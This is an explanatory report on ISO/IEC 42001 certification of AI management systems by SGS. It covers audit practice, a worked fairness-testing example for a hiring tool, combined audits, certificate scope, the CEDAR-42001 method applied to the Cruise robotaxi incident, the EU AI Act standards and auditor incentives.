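The auditor judges whether the organisation has a suitable process, whether staff followed it and whether the process affected decisions. The effect on decisions is the hardest to establish from documents. A delayed release or an abandoned feature is better evidence of it than a well-written assessment on its own.

Auditors can question the substance of a company's risk decisions to some extent. The company must design its risk assessment process to produce consistent, valid and comparable results, so an auditor can ask why it rated the same risk high for one product and low for a similar one. The company must also check whether its risk treatments work and revise them if they don't.

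The organisation decides which risks it accepts, which measure of fairness it uses and what result is good enough, within the law and its other obligations. The auditor doesn't replace those decisions with their own, and normally examines the organisation's test records rather than retesting the model. According to Sigman, the surveillance audits that follow the first audit concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of Annex A controls.

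### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Its impact assessment notes that the tool learned from past hiring decisions, most of which favoured men, and may overlook qualified women more often than qualified men. The assessment also identifies a foreseeable misuse, in which employers reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications.

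In the risk assessment, the company rates the consequences as serious for applicants, who could miss out on a job, and for itself, because it could face discrimination claims. The risk is above the level the company accepts. It chooses the Annex A control on verification and validation, and decides to test each new version on applications from people whom experienced recruiters have judged qualified. The share of qualified women whom the tool leaves off the shortlist may exceed the share of qualified men by no more than five percentage points. In its statement of applicability, the company gives this risk as the reason for the control. It also adds a control of its own by removing the button for rejecting applicants in bulk.

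The test record for one version looks like this:

| Test | Qualified men missed | Qualified women missed | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 of 500 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 8 points | Release blocked |
| Second, after retraining, with new applications | 55 of 500 (11%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 3 points | Release approved |

The auditor selects four of the year's twelve releases, including this one. For each, they check that the company set the limit before the test and that a manager approved the release after seeing the results. They also ask an engineer what happened when the first test failed. The failed test helps the company here because it shows that the control stopped a release.

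The company still chooses the measure. The first version shortlisted 82% of the qualified women and 90% of the qualified men, a ratio of 0.91, which would have passed a test that required at least 0.80, like the one in the lending example. The sample size also matters. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the gap is about four percentage points, so the true gap in the approved version could be as large as seven points. ISO/IEC 42001 sets neither the measure nor the sample size, but it requires methods that produce valid results. An auditor who knows some statistics could reasonably ask why the company thought 500 was enough.

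The auditor would probably raise a minor nonconformity if one of the four releases had passed its test but had no record of the manager's approval, since the control would have worked despite the missing paperwork.

The auditor would probably record a major nonconformity if three of the four releases had no separate results for men and women, and the engineer said the team had dropped the comparison in spring to save time. The company would then have no working control for one of its most serious risks, even though its statement of applicability still listed one.

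A large gap is not automatically a nonconformity. If the company had measured a gap of eight points and followed its own procedure for exceptions, and management had accepted the risk, the auditor might find that the system conformed. That finding would be harder to defend if the gap broke a discrimination law or a promise to customers, since the AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

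### Combining the audit with security and privacy

The company in the example must also protect applicants' personal data, so it may want certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and for ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy standard. Both share a structure with ISO/IEC 42001, so auditors can examine some subjects once for all three. They must still check every applicable requirement of each standard.

| Clauses | What auditors can examine together | What each standard still needs |
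|---|---|---|
| 4–5: context and leadership | Interviews with top management, company structure, general responsibilities | The scope of each system, and policies that meet each standard's requirements |
| 6: planning | The method for assessing risks, and a common risk register | AI impacts; security risks; privacy risks; the choice of controls for each standard |
| 7: support | Document control and the way the company keeps training records | Evidence of competence in AI, security and privacy |
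| 8: operation | Procedures for managing changes and incidents | Model tests; security records; records of how the company handles personal data |
| 9–10: evaluation and improvement | Internal audits, management reviews and corrective action | Evidence that these covered all three standards |

SGS's *How ISO/IEC 42001 integrates seamlessly with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001* (2026) goes further, giving the example of a bank that uses AI to detect fraud and reuses its asset registers, risk assessments and incident processes with "no duplication - only structured extension". That is true of the forms and procedures but too optimistic about their contents. A security risk assessment covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The hiring tool could be secure in all three respects and still overlook qualified women, so the company would have to add that risk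 separately.

Privacy overlaps more with the impact assessment, because both deal with harm to individuals. Annex B allows an organisation to use an existing privacy assessment if it covers the AI-specific issues well enough. For the hiring tool, a privacy assessment might cover how long the company keeps applications but not the tool's error rates.

The 2019 edition of ISO/IEC 27701 was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001, so an organisation needed an information security management system as a basis for privacy certification. The new edition, published in October 2025, is a standalone management system standard. A company can now combine AI and privacy certification without an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, although it still has to protect personal data. Older guidance, including the bibliography of ISO/IEC 42001, gives the earlier title, so readers may think the old dependence still applies. A client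 certified to the 2019 edition should ask SGS how and when it will move to the new one.

### How much time a combined audit saves

The general rules come from MD 11, a mandatory document from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023), which was one of Global ACI's two predecessors. The Singapore Accreditation Council hosts MD 11 on its website.

The certifier calculates the audit time for each standard and adds the results. It can then reduce the total by up to 20%, depending on how far the client has integrated its management systems and how many of the standards each auditor is qualified to audit. It may also have to add time, because a combined audit can be more complex.

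Suppose the separate calculations give 8.5 days for AI, 7 for information security and 4 for privacy, a total of 19.5 days. SGS sends two auditors, one qualified for all three standards and the other for two. Under MD 11, SGS counts how many standards beyond the first each auditor is qualified for, here two and one, and divides the sum by the maximum possible, four, to get 75%. If SGS judges that the client's systems are 70% integrated, the table in MD 11 gives a reduction of 15%, or about three days, so the combined audit would take about 16.6 days.

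If each auditor were qualified for only one standard, the client would get no reduction, however well it had integrated its systems. This could be a constraint while auditors qualified in AI are scarce. The team leader needs to be competent in only one of the standards, as long as competent auditors cover the others.

The auditors must confirm the level of integration in Stage 1, and SGS must change the audit time if the client overstated that level. SGS must also confirm throughout the certification cycle that the level has not changed.

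### When the client fails one standard

SGS can write one report for all the standards, but it must link each finding to the standard concerned. It must also consider whether a nonconformity under one standard affects the others. If nobody had tested the hiring tool for unequal error rates, the problem might concern only the AI certificate. If any employee could alter the model without permission, that would probably affect information security as well. A failure to carry out internal audits could affect all three.

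If SGS suspends or withdraws one of a company's certificates, IAF requires SGS to investigate the effect on the others, but they do not lapse automatically. A company could therefore lose its AI certificate and keep the one for information security, so its customers have reason to check which certificate it is advertising.

### What SGS has said about combined audits

When SGS announced its ANAB accreditation, the company's Aymeric Riverieulx said the accreditation would make it easier to integrate ISO/IEC 42001 with other standards for which ANAB had accredited SGS, including ISO/IEC 27001. SGS's May 2026 article says clients can integrate their audits and management reviews, but it gives no audit times and does not mention ISO/IEC 27701. SGS's service page for ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention combined audits.

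AI Clearing is the nearest thing to a public example. ContentEngine LLC's *SGS Issues World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management*, a repost of an SGS announcement, lists separate certificates for the AI, quality, workplace safety and information security parts of AI Clearing's integrated system. It does not state whether SGS issued all four certificates or audited any of the parts together.

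## What the certificate attests and what it leaves untested

Since the audit report is normally confidential, most customers see only the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prescribes most of what appears on it, so a certificate from SGS should contain the same items as one from any other accredited certifier. The rules permit an accreditation mark but do not require one.

| Item | What it shows | What to check |
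|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The certified client | Whether this company will sign the contract, rather than its parent or a sister company |
| Sites | The client's location, or each site if there are several | Whether the people who build or run the AI system work there |
| Scope | The client's certified activities, products and services | Whether the AI system in question is among them |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001 and its edition, 2023 | Whether the client has sent this certificate and not the one for information security |
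| Dates | When the certification took effect and when it expires | Whether SGS has suspended or withdrawn it since |
| Certificate number | The certificate's unique code | Whether it matches SGS's records |
| Certifier | The name and address of the SGS company that issued it | Whether that company has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation mark | The accreditation body, such as ANAB or SAC | If there is no mark, whether the certificate is accredited at all |

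A reader can look up the company's legal name in SGS's online directory of certified clients and compare the entry with the certificate. A genuine certificate may have no entry, because a certifier can restrict access at a client's request, for example for security reasons. If there is no entry, the reader can ask SGS, which has to confirm the client's name, location, standard, scope and status. The client might also share its statement of applicability, even if it refuses to share the audit report.

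### How scope limits the claim

A client sets the scope of its own management system and can keep that scope small. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, defines "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that is within the scope, so "top management" means the people who run that part. A bank could therefore have a single department certified, and the auditors might interview the head of that department and never meet the bank's board.

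SGS's certification of KPMG in India covers only the Gurugram and Noida offices, according to the press release *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management*, published in The Tribune. The release also lists KPMG offices in 19 Indian cities, so 17 of those cities are outside the certificate's scope. In the same release, KPMG's chief information officer speaks of "accountability in every AI solution we deliver". ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids clients to imply that a certification applies to sites or activities outside its scope. The remark is probably vague enough to pass as a statement of KPMG's ambitions, but a client of the Mumbai office could easily think the certificate covers that office.

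The release also doesn't specify which activities SGS certified at the two offices. The certification could cover the AI tools that KPMG's staff use, the AI services that KPMG sells, or both. A model built in Gurugram may serve clients all over India, so the list of offices is of limited use without a list of activities. The certificate itself should specify the activities and the legal entity, since KPMG in India consists of several firms.

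The public information about Brookcourt Solutions is even vaguer. SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Receives One of the UK’s First ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) describes an audit of the company's "AI development practices, governance processes and risk management systems", but does not give the sites or the wording of the scope. Xcina Consulting, which led the certification project, belongs to Brookcourt's parent company, Shearwater Group. In the announcement, Shearwater's chief executive presents the certificate as evidence of the whole group's expertise and invites other companies to hire Xcina. But the announcement names only Brookcourt as certified, so it gives customers of other Shearwater companies no evidence that SGS has audited those companies' AI.

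The wording of the scope can matter as much as the number of sites. Suppose the company that sells the tool for ranking job applicants has the scope "development and support of applicant-ranking software, Berlin". An employer can tell that the tool is included. If the scope were "provision of human resources software", the employer couldn't be sure. A scope of "use of AI in customer support" would exclude the tool, but the company could still truthfully advertise that it is certified.

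### A sound process and a sound AI system

ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes certification as an independent demonstration that a management system meets the standard, works in practice and can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives. The auditors reach that conclusion from a sample. They do not certify that any AI system is safe, fair or secure, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 also states that a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit. The hiring company would get the same certificate whether its tool overlooked qualified women one or five percentage points more often than qualified men, as long as five was within the company's limit and the rest of its process was in order.

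SGS has in places described accurately what the certificate attests. SGS's *Data and Artificial Intelligence* presents the certification as an assessment of "organizational readiness for trustworthy AI". When Cedars Digital received its certificate, an SGS representative said only that the company had established a governance framework in line with international standards. Cedars Digital's chief operating officer, not SGS, promised AI "governed properly, without compromise".

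SGS goes further on its sales page for the certificate, claiming that certification enables clients to "ensure that all relevant safeguards are in place" and that it confirms their system is "robust, compliant and future-ready". But the client decides which safeguards are relevant, and the auditors check only some of them. Safeguards that are in place may not always have the intended effect, as ISO/IEC warn in a note to their definition of a control. "Compliant" is right if it means compliant with ISO/IEC 42001, though a customer may take it to mean compliant with the law. It is hard to see how an auditor would check that a system is "future-ready". The standard's introduction makes a weaker claim, that an organisation that conforms "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

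In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) likewise describe ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for management systems, not a technical specification for individual AI systems. For a more technical assessment, they rebuilt the emotion-recognition model from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expressions. They then assessed the model with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about the properties of a single AI system.

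The original model's data did not include enough information about race, age and other characteristics to assess its fairness. After the researchers found better data, technical tests revealed further problems with the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. The researchers assessed only two of the catalogue's six areas, reliability and fairness, and the improved model met the criteria for both. They studied one system and assessed their own work. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might also have noticed that there were no fairness tests, but would not normally have run them.

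There is still a good case for certifying the process. A test result applies to one version of a system, and the company may replace that version within weeks. If the company tests every release and blocks the bad ones, its process also protects people from faults in versions built after the audit. Testing a model also cannot reveal organisational failures, such as nobody reading the complaints about it or engineers being afraid to delay a launch.

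Research on ISO 14001, an older standard for environmental management, gives this argument some support. ISO 14001 also certifies a process and sets no limits on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certification reduced their emissions more than the others. The paper tried to correct for the fact that companies choose whether to become certified, but a study of this kind can't rule out that more careful companies were more likely to apply.

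It is uncertain whether the same holds for AI. Neither Autischer and colleagues nor *CEDAR-42001* compares companies that have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with companies that don't. Such a comparison would also be difficult so soon, because the earliest certificates reached the end of their first three years only in late 2026, and harm from AI has no measure as convenient as tonnes of emissions.

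### CEDAR-42001 and the Cruise robotaxi

*CEDAR-42001* is an attempt to learn more from the evidence an audit already collects. It is for AI that controls physical machines, such as vehicles and robots. For each of its 159 audit questions, an assessor records the evidence, judges how far the organisation meets the requirement and notes how serious a failure would be. Software then applies 26 rules to classify the answer as a conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or not assessed.

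In a second stage, which a normal audit would not include, the assessor scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities: how traceable it is, how consistently staff apply it, how well the organisation monitors it, whether the organisation improves it, and how well it connects the different parts of the machine. The assessor also identifies the part concerned, such as the sensors, the decision-making software or human supervision. The assessment software uses these entries to calculate how mature the practice is, compares the result with a target based on the risk, and recommends an action.

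The Ben-Gurion University researchers first tried this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional company for which they had written a full set of policies and records. Of the 159 answers, 143 were conformities. The researchers averaged each answer's scores for monitoring, improvement and connection between parts, and called an answer "high assurance" if the average was at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conformities (34%) reached that level. Under four other definitions of high assurance, the share ranged from 22% to 46%.

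These percentages describe an invented company, so they don't show how common the gap is among real ones. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, any of which would have blocked a certificate. The example is useful because it shows that a company can meet a requirement with a procedure its staff follow, yet have little evidence that the procedure works. Another of Meridian's faults was leaving its fleet's communication network out of the management system's scope, although the network carried the robots' stop commands.

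The second application was to a real incident in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, but then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. It had lost track of the pedestrian, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how Cruise communicated and reported the incident.

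Using public documents, the researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. The second stage distinguishes between two of the major ones, which an ordinary audit would have graded the same even though different people need to fix them. One concerned Cruise's communication about the incident and required changes in governance. The other concerned the control software, which should have kept the taxi still.

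The researchers' analysis does not show that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would have prevented the incident. They already knew what had gone wrong, and documents about an accident seldom mention what a company did well. They also analysed Cruise as a case, not as a company with a certified system. An auditor visiting a few months earlier could have asked how Cruise tested its software for rare events after a collision, but would have had to think of that question or happen to select that manoeuvre from a great many others. An auditor might have had a better chance of noticing weaknesses in how the company escalated and reported incidents, because any management system audit examines those procedures.

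One analyst wrote the questions in *CEDAR-42001*, and the researchers have not tested whether different assessors would give the same answers. They also state that their method does not replace penetration tests, safety analysis or other technical work.

### What AI Clearing's data certificate adds

A client that wants to demonstrate more than general governance can get a narrower certificate. SGS's *World’s First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management* (2025) announced one for the construction-monitoring company AI Clearing. The standard covers data quality management for analytics and machine learning.

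SGS's auditors reviewed how AI Clearing acquires and labels data, which quality measures and controls it uses, whether it can trace its datasets, how data quality enters into model development, and how the company improves these practices. In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, data accounts for five of the 38 controls in Annex A, and auditors must divide their time between data and everything else they review. In the narrower data audit, they can follow a dataset from the building site to the trained model.

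SGS is still auditing a process. ISO/IEC (2024) states that the standard "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". SGS's announcement says the standard makes the data behind AI models "accurate, traceable and fit for purpose", but a standard without required metrics cannot support so strong a claim. SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* makes the more cautious claim that the certificate confirms "the effective implementation of the standard's requirements".

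SGS says that AI Clearing had over 15 million labelled data points, so a 2% error rate would mean more than 300,000 wrong labels. The company could estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point by having experts recheck about 3,000 labels chosen at random. An auditor can ask whether the company does something like this, how it selects the labels and what it does with the result. A customer still couldn't learn from the certificate whether the error rate was 2% or 6%, and so should ask the company for the figure.

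Some certificates do apply to a product. According to SGS's *Digital News*, the chip-design company Synopsys was the first to achieve product certification under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. That certificate concerns a hardware design, whereas AI Clearing's two certificates concern how the company works.

### The EU AI Act

CEN, one of Europe's official standards organisations, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, without changing the text. A certificate under the standard proves no more than it did before, although the new name, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, makes the standard look like part of EU law.

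A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the EU's AI Act presumes that a high-risk AI system whose provider follows the standard meets the corresponding requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it is then up to the authorities to prove otherwise. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, warns that many people wrongly expect this presumption from any harmonised standard, cited or not.

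The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, and lets the organisation decide how much to accept. In the Act, risk means the likelihood and severity of harm, and the provider has to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever its own objectives are.

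The Commission therefore requested a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system in Article 17 of the Act. CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI, the British standards body and certifier, describes EN 18286 as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001. This description is compatible with the Commission's view if "aligned" means that a company can reuse much of its existing system, such as document control and internal audits. The company must still check each requirement of EN 18286 separately.

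Even EN 18286 covers only part of the Act. The Commission has also requested standards on risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reported that these were still in development. A provider that follows EN 18286 today therefore gets the presumption for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy of its AI or the quality of its data.

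After the standards missed their deadlines, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, which would include the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can help a company prepare, and the company could show it to an authority as evidence of its efforts. But when SGS advertises that its services help "ensure your AI systems meet legal requirements", it means a range of assessments and evaluations, and a buyer should not read this as describing the certificate.

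### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

How far a reader can trust the certificate also depends on the auditors' incentives, since the client chooses and pays SGS. Some of the strongest evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial there with 473 plants.

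The 240 plants in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had independent teams repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone.

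SGS has much the same incentive, but its setting probably makes outright falsification less likely. SGS has accreditations and an international reputation to lose, someone outside the audit team makes the certification decision, and accreditation bodies observe some of its audits. A client with a nonconformity can usually fix it and still get the certificate, so it has less reason to want a false report than a factory facing a penalty.

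Other differences point the opposite way. A second team can measure pollution again, but deciding whether a nonconformity is minor or major takes judgement, so a lenient auditor would be hard to catch, even for an assessor in the same room. Auditors also usually know when an accreditation body is watching them. The trial's repeat measurements were a stricter check because auditors could not tell which of their readings someone would measure again. The 59% and 7% are therefore no guide to how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are undeserved. The trial does give accreditation bodies a reason to try sending a second team to repeat a random selection of audits without telling the first team which ones.
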